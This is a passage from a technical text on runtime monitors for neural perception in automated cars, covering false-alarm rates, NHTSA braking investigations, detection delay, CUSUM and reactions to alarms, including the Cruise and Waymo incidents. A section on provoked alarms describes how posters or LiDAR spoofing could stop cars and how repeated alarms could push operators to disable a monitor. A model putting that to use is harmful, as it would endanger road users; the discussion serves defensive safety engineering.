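The base rate had a large effect here too. When the study counted every missed object as an error, 55% of the fuzzy monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 46% of the random alarms. The random alarms were correct that often because the object detector missed something in nearly half the images.

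All these figures are for single images. In the study's driving scenario, the tracking software loses a stopped car only after nine missed images in a row, and a crash follows after five more. Most single misses would not be part of a run that long, so neither the safety gain nor the loss of availability can be treated as a rate for actual driving.

### Investigations of unwarranted braking

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has investigated several production cars' automatic emergency braking systems that drivers say brake for no reason. Nothing suggests that an out-of-distribution detector triggered these events, but a monitor that brakes after a false alarm would have much the same effect on the traffic behind.

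Claims Journal (2019) reported that NHTSA was investigating the Nissan Rogue after more than 840 complaints about a problem linked to 14 crashes and five injuries. Nissan had already told customers about a free software update, and NHTSA set out to examine the cause and whether Nissan's measures were adequate.

The largest case concerns the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA opened it in February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about what owners often called phantom braking. When the agency closed the case on 29 June 2026, about 25,900 incidents had been reported among 695,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Tesla supplied most of the reports. The summary lists no crashes or injuries.

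Two other investigations have moved from preliminary evaluation to engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. One covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), which opened that stage in January 2025, cites 475 reports, three of them alleging a crash. Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system's limits, but many owners said that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal.

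The other investigation concerns Daimler trucks. FreightWaves' *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking* reported that it began with 18 complaints and covered about 250,000 trucks. By April 2026 NHTSA had 32 reports and had extended the investigation to Western Star trucks. In its letter to the company, *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for any requirements on the false positive rate and the receiver operating characteristic curve. It also asked how the system handles objects that aren't there, how far a sensor can be out of alignment before the truck detects it, and whether other vehicles' radars can interfere. These questions point to possible causes, but they aren't findings.

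Nissan had about one alleged crash for every 60 reports, Honda had about one for every 160, and Tesla had none in 25,900. The break-even figure in the earlier example was one in 1,100. The complaints don't show whether real systems meet such a figure, because a driver who has crashed is much more likely to file a report than one who was merely startled. They also can't be used to calculate a rate per hour, because nobody knows how many events went unreported.

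The same trade-off affects regulation. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a US rule from 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles and includes two false-activation scenarios, one in which the car drives over a steel plate in the road and one in which it passes between two parked cars. Two scenarios can expose an obvious flaw but can't establish a false-activation rate as low as one in nine hours.

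On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving major carmakers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests had shown that 2025 models struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked the public for data on false braking and its risks. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group's objection that the delay endangers everyone on the road. Failures to detect pedestrians in the meantime also cause harm, so a regulator has to weigh false alarms against missed detections, much as an engineer does when setting a threshold.

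### Alarms provoked on purpose

An attacker who wants to get past a detector has to mislead the model and keep the score below the threshold. An attacker who wants to stop the car has a much easier task, because one condition is enough:

s(x′) > t

An attacker may be able to trigger an OOD detector without a specially crafted input, even when the model is right about everything in the scene. The detector exists to flag unusual scenes, so a strange poster, a bright lamp or an odd costume might be enough. Improving its ability to recognise unusual inputs would not help, because it would already be working as designed.

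A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable. A more sensitive detector can increase this risk. As a simple model, suppose the scores of ordinary images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker's poster adds 4 to the score.

| Threshold | False alarms per hour without an attack | Chance of an alarm per image with the poster |
|---|---|---|
| **4.75** | 0.1 | 23% |
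| **3** | 146 | 84% |

Lowering the detector's alarm threshold makes attacks harder to hide, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car by setting off the alarm deliberately. Requiring several alarms in a row before the car stops gives little protection, because a poster that triggers the detector stays in view for seconds. The same poster also affects every passing car that runs the same software.

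Research on attacks against detectors has focused on evasion, but some of the same techniques could trigger alarms. For example, a laser attack that adds false points to LiDAR data may set off a monitor that checks whether the camera and LiDAR agree. If any single failed check stops the car, each additional check gives the attacker another way to stop it. Requiring two checks to fail reduces that risk but makes evasion easier.

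What an attacker gains by provoking an alarm depends on how the system reacts. Handing control back to an attentive driver is mostly a nuisance, but if a driverless car reacts by stopping in its lane, a few posters could block a street. The security assessment should therefore treat a provoked stop as damage in its own right and rate its feasibility separately from that of evasion. An attacker might also combine the two by provoking alarms until the operator raises the threshold or switches the monitor off, and then using an attack that the original settings would have caught.

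### When people ignore or disable alarms

People learn from the alarms they experience. Someone who drives 300 hours a year with the detector from the base-rate example would get about 32 false alarms in that time, and one real alarm every three and a half years. Ignoring the alarm would seem right nearly every time. Human-factors researchers call this learned tendency to ignore alarms the cry-wolf effect.

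In two complaints to NHTSA, drivers report switching off automatic functions because of unjustified braking. In *NHTSA Complaint #11471539*, published on the website VehicleFlaws, the owner of a 2022 Tesla Model Y says the car braked sharply without cause three times within 10 to 20 minutes on a California highway. After the third time, the owner turned cruise control off and drove on for another couple of hours. In *NHTSA Complaint #11687450*, the owner of a 2025 Model Y reports switching off automatic emergency braking before a drive to prevent such events. The system comes back on for the next drive, and the owner wants a way to disable it permanently. These unverified accounts from two people can't establish how common the behaviour is, but they show that false alarms can lead a driver to switch off the whole function, including the reactions that would have been correct.

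Turning the function back on for every drive limits the loss, but doesn't make drivers trust it. Organisations can also adapt to false alarms. If dealers tell customers that unneeded braking is normal, as some Honda owners reported, fewer events may reach the engineers who could fix the cause. A fleet operator that gets too many alarms may raise the threshold, and the coverage figure measured at the old threshold then no longer applies.

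An engineer can include this behaviour in the calculation. If a monitor catches a share c of dangerous errors, people leave it on for a share a of driving time, and they respond correctly to a share r of its real alarms, then

effective share = c × a × r

If a monitor detects 95% of dangerous errors, is switched on 80% of the time, and the driver responds correctly to 60% of its warnings, it controls only 46% of dangerous errors, assuming the three factors are independent. If the system reacts automatically, the response doesn't depend on a driver, but the monitor's availability still does wherever the owner can switch it off.

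## Detection delay and the time available to react

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for braking to help. A detector should therefore get credit only for the dangerous errors it catches in time.

### The interval and its parts

Safety engineers call the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI). Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, take this definition from the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts this definition to connected devices and adds the assumption that no protective mechanism acts in the meantime.

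Mauser and Wagner (2024), in *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, explain how the parts fit together. The fault detection time runs from the fault to its detection, and the fault reaction time runs from there until the system reaches a safe state. Their sum is the fault handling time, which has to be shorter than the FTTI:

fault detection time + fault reaction time = fault handling time < FTTI

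Suppose a camera freezes and could cause a hazardous event 0.5 seconds later. After 0.1 seconds, a check detects that the picture has stopped changing, and the system needs another 0.2 seconds to switch to a second camera. The fault handling time is therefore 0.3 seconds, which leaves 0.2 seconds to spare.

Engineers have to decide how much of the interval to allot to detection and how much to reaction. ISO 26262 requires this but offers very little guidance, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). The end of the interval is also uncertain. Jones and colleagues write that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs in a test, but judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. They propose using distance, relative speed, visibility and other factors to calculate a hazard score between 0 and 100, and ending the interval when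 the score crosses an agreed threshold.

### Thirteen images at 50 km/h

In the emergency braking example, the car travels at v = 13.9 m/s and can brake at a = 8 m/s². Its braking distance is v²/2a, or about 12 metres. If a pedestrian steps out at distance d, the latest time to begin full braking is

t = (d − v²/2a) / v

With d = 25 metres, t is 0.93 seconds. We assume that the brakes take about 0.2 seconds to build up pressure and that normal processing, from the camera to the braking decision, takes 0.3 seconds. That leaves about 0.43 seconds, or 13 images, for the detector.

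This calculation treats the hazardous event as the moment when a collision becomes unavoidable. Without braking, the car would hit the pedestrian after 1.8 seconds. A car that starts braking at the last possible moment stops after 2.7 seconds, so if the hazardous event were the collision itself, the car's fault handling time would seem too long even though it stops without hitting the pedestrian.

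The time left for the detector changes quickly with speed and distance.

| Speed | Pedestrian 15 m ahead | 25 m ahead | 40 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30 km/h** | 0.78 s | 1.98 s | 3.78 s |
| **40 km/h** | 0.16 s | 1.06 s | 2.41 s |
| **50 km/h** | none | 0.43 s | 1.51 s |
| **60 km/h** | none | none | 0.86 s |

At 60 km/h, the car can't stop within 25 metres even if the pedestrian model works perfectly. The same is true at 50 km/h on a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s².

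Late braking still reduces harm, but less than one might expect. In the 50 km/h example, the car hits the pedestrian at 17 km/h if braking starts 0.1 seconds too late, and at 24 km/h if it starts 0.2 seconds too late.

### What uses up the time

Some of the delay comes from sampling. A camera that takes 30 images a second can miss the start of an event by up to 33 milliseconds. At 10 images a second, the rate in SMIRK, it can miss the start by up to 100 milliseconds, and it takes only four images in 0.43 seconds.

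Computing time adds to the delay. In the timings by Sun and colleagues, classifying and scoring an image took between 7 and 36 milliseconds, depending on the detector. If the detector runs in parallel with the pedestrian model, much of its computing time may overlap with the 0.3 seconds of normal processing. An ensemble that needs ten runs of 7 milliseconds each, one after another, takes 70 milliseconds, so a single processor could score only every third image. Mauser and Wagner note that when a function is spread over many control units, each one contributes to the delay. Moving the work to a central computer can shorten the delay, but a fault in that computer can then disable everything at once.

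Rules that combine several images often take the most time. Suppose a detector flags each bad image with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. It needs two images on average to produce one flag, but 14 to produce three in a row. With the 13 images available, it would produce three in a row about 62% of the time. A coverage figure that ignores delay would be 100%, because the detector would catch every such event if it had unlimited time.

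Averaging causes a similar delay. If the monitor averages the last 30 scores and the score suddenly jumps, the average has risen by only 43% of the jump after 13 images.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports how long a robot's two-computer system took to detect four kinds of fault. The measurements show how much of the detection delay can be deliberate.

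| Fault | Detection time |
|---|---|
| **Neural network chip hangs** | 2 ms |
| **Supply voltage drops** | 38 ms |
| **Regular "still running" signal stops** | 52 ms |
| **Sensor fault** | 2,010 ms |

The designers set waiting times of 50 and 2,000 milliseconds for the last two to avoid reacting to brief disturbances. With the longer wait, a car at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres before the system detected the sensor fault. The robot has a second computer that keeps working for the roughly 40 seconds the first takes to restart, but an emergency brake with a single camera has no such backup.

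### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor can't directly observe that the model has missed someone. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, point out that many monitored systems can measure the state they need to check, but a perception system has no correct answer to compare its output with while the car is driving. The monitor has to rely on indirect signs, and a single image may provide only weak ones. Waiting for more images gives stronger evidence but lets the car get closer to the person.

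Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this trade-off. One of its standard methods is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from quality control in the 1950s. If sₜ is the detector's score for image t, the monitor calculates

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

starting from C₀ = 0, and raises an alarm when Cₜ reaches a threshold h. The constant k lies between the average normal score and the average abnormal one. Normal scores therefore tend to pull the sum towards zero, while abnormal scores push it up.

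Suppose normal scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and abnormal scores average 2. If CUSUM uses k = 1 and h = 5, the scores 0.3, 2.4, 1.9, 3.1 and 2.2 give sums of 0, 1.4, 2.3, 4.4 and 5.6, so the alarm comes on the fifth image. These settings produce about one false alarm an hour if the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. A rule that checks each image separately would need a threshold of about 4.3 to match that rate, and none of the five scores reaches it. On average, that rule would take about three seconds to detect the change, compared with 0.19 seconds for CUSUM.

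The next table gives approximate average delays for CUSUM at 30 images a second, with k halfway between the normal and abnormal averages.

| Average time between false alarms | Delay if scores rise by 1 standard deviation | Delay if scores rise by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1 minute** | 0.39 s | 0.12 s |
| **1 hour** | 0.66 s | 0.19 s |
| **1,000 hours** | 1.12 s | 0.30 s |

The delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Reducing false alarms from one an hour to one in 1,000 hours adds only 0.11 seconds to the delay in the last column. Separating normal from abnormal images more clearly has a larger effect, because doubling the rise in the score cuts the delay by about 70%.

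These are average delays, so some events will take longer to detect. An engineer needs to know the share of events detected within 0.43 seconds, which an average doesn't show. Successive video frames aren't independent, so CUSUM will add up the high scores from a few seconds of harmless glare. Engineers therefore have to set h using recorded drives, and the resulting delays will probably be longer than those in the table.

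### Designing the detector and the model together

Detectors also take computing time away from the model. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, noted that researchers had studied how to run detectors on limited hardware less than they had studied detectors' accuracy. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, then studied an object detector and an out-of-distribution detector that share one small graphics processor.

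The test system ran on a Jetson Nano, a small computer with 2 GB of memory. The two networks had to take turns on the processor and finish within 250 milliseconds, a rate of four images a second. The system discarded any late result. A larger input image makes either network more accurate but slower, so improving one can cause the other to miss its deadline.

Yuhas and Easwaran combined these effects in a single measure of risk:

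risk = 3 × P(no braking when needed) + 1 × P(braking when not needed)

The weights reflect a judgement that failing to brake is three times as severe. Either network could trigger the brakes. The images came from a driving simulator with ten levels of artificial rain, and the eight heaviest counted as OOD. An automatic search then varied the image sizes, thresholds and type of OOD detector.

| System | Object detector's image | OOD detector's image | Risk | Processor in use |
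|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object detector only, 4 images/s** | 192 × 192 | none | 0.634 | 93% |
| **Both, 4 images/s** | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 0.210 | 92% |
| **Both, 3 images/s** | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 0.274 | 66% |
| **Both, 5 images/s** | no workable design | | | |

At four images a second, the search chose a smaller image for the object detector to leave time for the OOD detector, and the total risk still fell by two-thirds, from 0.634 to 0.210. (The paper's headline figure of 42.3% is the absolute drop.) Allowing more time per image, at three images a second, did not reduce the risk further, because the networks' accuracy had become the limit. The search always selected an OOD detector that only compresses the image. An autoencoder that also rebuilds the image missed too many deadlines.

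The experiment is a good argument for designing the two networks together, but the resulting brake would be unusable. More than half of the remaining risk came from unneeded braking, which means the system braked without cause in over 10% of the images. This is partly because any OOD alarm triggered the brakes and most of the images showed heavy rain. Yuhas and Easwaran also assumed that results for successive images are independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

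The system would also be slow for the 50 km/h example. If a pedestrian appears just after the camera takes an image, the next image could come 250 milliseconds later and its result another 250 milliseconds after that. After these delays and the brake build-up, 230 milliseconds would remain, which isn't enough to process a second image. Faster hardware would help, such as the small computer on which De Martino and colleagues' detector processed 75 images a second.

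### When the interval starts

The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) starts when a fault occurs. That moment is clear when a camera freezes, but a functional insufficiency is present from the day the manufacturer releases the software. By that definition, the interval for a model that can't recognise a man carrying a mattress would begin months or years before the car meets him. Definitions differ even for ordinary faults. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines *fault detection time* as the time from a failure to the detection of the resulting fault.

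One alternative is to start timing when a triggering condition activates the insufficiency. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The weakness has no effect until the car follows a slower vehicle round a curve, when the radar detects that vehicle late.

Another option is to start timing at the model's first wrong output. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, argue that a single error is usually harmless, because the car can make up for a brief lack of braking by braking harder afterwards. They therefore define hazardous patterns of errors, for example by the total time the model misses an obstacle during an approach, whether in one stretch or several.

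The stopped-car scenario on which the fuzzy monitor's evaluation is based is an example of such a pattern. *The missing link* (2021) analysed a car that brakes gently from 40 km/h behind a stopped vehicle, using a LiDAR detector at 10 scans a second. In the worst case, the software loses track of the stopped vehicle 19.65 metres ahead and accelerates. After another 0.48 seconds, or five scans, even the car's strongest braking can't prevent a crash. The tracking software tolerates nine misses before it loses the vehicle, so the monitor has 14 scans, or about 1.4 seconds, from the first miss. The extra time from those nine scans isn't available in the 50 km/h example, because the tracker has no earlier detections of a pedestrian who has just stepped out.

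The study also calculated how likely 14 misses are. The LiDAR detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of ordinary scans, and the study used 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses were independent, the chance of at least 14 in an approach of 55 scans would be about 1 in 87,000. But according to the study, a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. In that case, the other 13 misses could follow directly from the first.

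The starting point for measuring delay can decide whether a detector counts as fast enough. Suppose the 50 km/h car turns towards a low sun, and 20 seconds later the glare makes the model miss a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead. A detector that raises an alarm two seconds after the turn is too slow if the limit of 0.43 seconds applies from the turn, even though the alarm comes 18 seconds before the pedestrian appears. If engineers instead measure how long each alarm comes before the last moment at which braking would work, they don't have to decide when the insufficiency "occurred".

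### Slow changes and sudden events

Fog that builds up over several minutes gives a monitor time to average many images. Suppose visibility falls steadily from 200 to 40 metres in five minutes, and the monitor should react at 60 metres. If averaging delays the alarm by 30 seconds, visibility will be 44 metres when the alarm is raised. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 19 metres to stop, including half a second for processing and brake build-up, so the delay is acceptable.

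If a car enters a fog bank at 50 km/h and visibility falls over a stretch of 50 metres, the car drives through the change in 3.6 seconds. A monitor with a 30-second delay would raise its alarm about 400 metres further on.

Running a slow monitor and a fast one side by side covers both cases, but their false alarms add up. If each is allowed one false alarm every 18 hours, the pair can raise one every nine hours. The slow monitor also needs a fixed reference for normal conditions. If the reference keeps adjusting to recent images to cope with changing light, it may gradually absorb the fog, and the monitor will never raise an alarm.

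An alarm about fog or low sun can be useful even if the detector is too slow to flag a missed pedestrian in time. If the car responds by slowing from 50 to 30 km/h and a pedestrian then steps out 25 metres ahead, the time left for detection is 1.98 seconds instead of 0.43.

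## Reactions to an alarm in road vehicles

A car can respond to an alarm in several ways, including slowing down. Choosing a response is difficult because an alarm indicates only that perception may be wrong, not what is on the road. If a detector flags an image in which the pedestrian model found nobody, there may be a person ahead, a plastic sheet or nothing at all.

The reaction to an alarm has to be safe without the suspect input. A car whose camera input is suspect can slow down using only its brakes and wheel speed sensors. If it swerves around an obstacle that only the camera has detected, it is still relying on the camera.

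Ferreira and colleagues found that studies of monitors usually stop at raising a simple flag and don't investigate what the system should do next. Hodge and colleagues treat the response to an alert as part of deployment, when developers should specify the immediate action, how to assess the alert's impact and how to fix the underlying problem.

### How strongly to react

The earlier decision rule compared ignoring an alarm with reacting to it, but a car can usually react mildly or strongly. Let p be the probability that a person is in the car's path when the alarm sounds. The losses below are invented and scaled so that a gentle slowdown counts as 1.

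| Reaction | Cost of the reaction itself | Harm if a person is there | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carry on** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000p |
| **Slow down gently** | 1 | 300 | 1 + 300p |
| **Brake hard** | 20 | 50 | 20 + 50p |

Carrying on has the lowest expected loss if p, the probability that the alarm is real, is below about 0.14%, and braking hard has the lowest if p is above 7.6%. Between these values, the car should slow down gently. In the earlier example, one alarm in 115 was real, which gives an expected loss of 8.7 for carrying on, 3.6 for slowing down and 20.4 for braking hard. A detector far too unreliable to trigger an emergency stop can therefore still justify a lower speed.

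New evidence changes p. If the alarm persists, or the radar detects an object where the camera shows empty road, the car can react more strongly, but it has to do so while there is still time to brake.

| Reaction | What it relies on | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Log the event** | Nothing further | Brief, weak alarms | No protection at the time |
| **Stop using one sensor** | Other sensors, and knowing which one is wrong | Hardware faults | The other sensors may share the problem |
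| **Slow down and widen margins** | Brakes and speed measurement | Fog, low sun, unexplained alarms | Faster traffic behind |
| **Ask a person** | Someone who can answer in time | Confusing scenes | Delay |
| **Pull over** | A clear view of the roadside and the lanes to cross | Lasting faults | Hitting someone on the way |
| **Stop in the lane** | Brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane | No trustworthy view of the roadside | Blocked traffic, a crash from behind |
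| **Brake hard** | Brakes | Strong evidence of an imminent collision | A crash from behind |

Pulling over demands more from perception than stopping in the lane, because the car has to find the edge of the road and make sure that nobody is standing there. A car whose camera could be unreliable may do less harm on a quiet street by stopping where it is, but on a motorway a car stopped in its lane is a serious hazard.

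### Matching the reaction to the cause

After a sensor fault, the car can switch to a backup. Software can also fill in damaged pixels from their surroundings, which Ferreira and colleagues list as a possible remedy. This is risky for a braking function, because a person hidden by the damaged pixels won't reappear in the repaired image.

In fog, one possible reaction is to use software that removes haze from the camera image. This may help the model, but it can't restore detail that never reached the camera, so slowing down is the more dependable reaction.

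For a novel object, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any reaction that depends on a better answer from the model, since the model has no category for the object. The car can still treat the space as occupied and keep clear of it. When the model's output is split between two familiar categories, such as car and truck, they suggest that a broader label like "vehicle" might be enough.

A suspected attack is harder to handle, because the attacker may have triggered the alarm to make the car stop. The car should therefore slow down instead of stopping, rely more on a sensor that the attacker would have had to fool separately, and send the recording to the manufacturer's security team.

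When an alarm sounds, its cause is usually unknown, so the first reaction has to be tolerable for every possible cause. Slowing down moderately usually is, and it gives the car time to narrow down the cause. For example, a disturbance that stays on the same pixels while the scene moves suggests a dirty lens or a sensor fault, whereas one that moves with an object suggests that the object is the cause.

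### With and without a driver

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible for the car. Whether such a system can safely switch itself off after an alarm depends on its function. Emergency braking is a backup that the driver rarely needs, but if steering assistance switches off halfway round a bend, nothing steers the car until the driver reacts.

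A driverless car that stops after an alarm must still steer and detect anything in its path while it brakes. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it needs 7 seconds and 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and 17 seconds and 278 metres from 120 km/h. If the alarm concerns the main camera, the car needs another source of perception that is good enough to use until it stops. Ferreira and colleagues describe switching to a simpler controller, a form of runtime assurance, as the most common reaction to a detected error. But they point out that simple controllers that work without learned perception are hard to design for cars. Many systems therefore hand control to a driver or brake hard instead, and both can be dangerous.

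### Takeover requests and minimal risk conditions

Some automated cars drive themselves but need a person who can take over on request. *The UN GTR for ADS*, vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT's summary of new UN rules, calls this person the fallback user. The rules distinguish features that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) from features that don't (ADSF-2).

A takeover request works only if the car can drive safely until the person is ready. If that takes 10 seconds, the car covers 139 metres at 50 km/h. The monitor in the braking example has 0.43 seconds, so a takeover request cannot help when the system fails to detect a pedestrian. Takeover requests suit problems that develop slowly, such as thickening fog or the car nearing the limit of its ODD.

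If nobody takes over, or there is nobody to ask, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should end in a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) uses the definition from the engineering society SAE, which describes a condition that a user or the automated system brings the vehicle to so as to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the name overstates how safe the condition is. The definition requires only a stable stop that reduces risk, and the remaining risk may be far from minimal.

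The new UN rules use a more modest term, "mitigated risk condition". According to a proposed guidance text summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition but not how. The car is expected to come to a full stop with its parking brake on. The text's examples are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot. These options differ greatly in risk, so a manufacturer has to justify its choice for each situation.

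According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but the text doesn't require a report if the car stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. (A resulting crash would presumably fall under other reporting duties.) A company could therefore record every manoeuvre as a success even if its cars regularly stopped in unsafe places, such as on tram tracks. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that cars must aim for a safe stopping place after leaving their ODD, whether or not they have a fallback user.

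### Status of the UN rules

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. Countries write one version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

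Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation is considered adopted and takes effect on the same day, which a UN official quoted by CTV News expects to be in January 2027. The United States, where both incidents below took place, is not a party to the agreement.

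Delegations are already working on amendments. GlobalAutoRegs lists proposals that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group submitted for a meeting in October 2026. Under these proposals, the car would have to:

- keep safe control until the handover is complete, reducing its own steering and braking gradually as the person takes over
- check that the person is physically able to operate the controls and has responded appropriately
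- bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if the person isn't ready when the time runs out
- skip the handover and go straight to that condition if there was never enough time for one.

The last point would rule out a takeover request as the reaction to a sudden danger. A British paper for the same meeting lists collisions, faults and leaving the ODD as reasons for going to a mitigated risk condition. A 2023 collision in San Francisco shows that doing so after a collision can cause serious harm.

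### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing a junction beside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Koopman reconstructs what followed from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

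| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **−2.9 s** | The Nissan hits the pedestrian, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| **−2.0 s** | The Cruise software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| **−0.78 s** | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| **−0.25 s** | The software commands braking and steering because something occupies the space ahead |
| **0 s** | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
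| **1.78 s** | The car comes to a stop, with the pedestrian underneath |
| **1.83 s** | It moves off again to pull over |
| **Within 5 s** | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| **5.8 s** | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| **8.8 s** | The car stops for good |

It dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h, which severely worsened her injuries. Without the wheel-slip check, it might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

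The pullover, a minimal risk manoeuvre, relied on the perception that had just failed. The software used tracking data from immediately before the impact to decide what kind of collision had occurred, but by then the pedestrian was so close that the car's body largely hid her from its LiDAR. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. An error in the car's map also contributed to the car moving off.

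The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so Koopman treats the incident as a case of functional insufficiency. An alarm for unusual images might not have helped, but a simpler check over time could have. The software had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute, lost her beside the car and then registered a collision, which was enough to conclude that the car should stay still even without knowing where she was. The check that did limit the harm measured wheel slip and did not need a camera.

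Koopman argues that in such cases a car shouldn't move until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath. He also considers a brief wait for remote staff justified, even if it blocks the road. Here the wait could have been short, since the staff connected within five seconds and saw the pedestrian on the bonnet in a slightly delayed video. The argument for moving is that stationary robotaxis block traffic and emergency vehicles, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier strandings may have influenced the design. Clearing the lane is the better choice after most minor bumps, but moving when the car should have waited can kill someone, which is far worse than delaying traffic for some minutes.

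Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to its defect report to NHTSA, the collision detection subsystem determined whether a car pulled over or stayed put. Cruise had already updated its supervised test fleet over the air and would update the driverless cars before they returned to service, according to the recall notice from NHTSA (2023). Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported Cruise's estimate that, without the update, another such crash with a risk of serious injury could occur about once every 10 to 100 million miles. A test fleet would be unlikely to encounter such an event before launch, so engineers have to find it by analysis or simulation.

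California's Department of Motor Vehicles also suspended Cruise's driverless permit. The department accused the company of not disclosing the pullover and the dragging, according to the law firm's report published by Cruise (2024).

### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several driverless Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

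In this case, perception appears to have worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo doesn't say how many cars were delayed or for how long.

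Requesting help from a person is a sensible reaction for a single car but can fail for a whole fleet, because one cause can make many cars request help at once. Suppose 20 people can together answer 40 requests a minute, and 10 arrive each minute on a normal day, so hardly anyone waits. If a power failure raises arrivals to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. Average demand is therefore a poor guide to how many staff a company needs.

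As the failure continued, Waymo paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that Waymo was rolling out an update that gives the whole fleet information about regional power failures so that the cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also announced changes to its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

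Knowing about a power failure helps because it changes how likely it is that a signal that looks dark is really off. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is off, and that the camera fails to see one lit signal in 10,000. When the software reports a dark signal, the chance that it really is off is only about 50%, so asking a person for confirmation is reasonable. In an area where 90% of signals have lost power, the chance is above 99.99%, and a person looking at the same picture can add very little. The car still has to make sure that the cross traffic is giving way, because it can't infer that from the power failure.

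Neither incident was an attack. The Cruise car moved before anyone could advise it, but some Waymo cars stood still because nobody had answered yet. A car that asks for help therefore needs a time limit and a second reaction when that limit expires. At a dark junction, it could proceed slowly once the other vehicles have stopped, or park before reaching the junction. After a collision with a person, it should stay where it is however long the answer takes. The UN rules may eventually cover this. Another British paper from autumn 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests possible new requirements for how an automated car must perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

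## Reactions to an alarm in aircraft and robots

Unlike a car, which can usually park if its request for help goes unanswered, an aeroplane has to keep flying after any alarm until it reaches a place to land, because its wings produce lift only while air flows over them. A multicopter drone or an air taxi can hover, but hovering drains the battery, so it only postpones the decision. The nearest thing to a safe state in the air is flight under simpler control, with enough fuel or charge left to land somewhere else.

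### Handing over to a simpler controller

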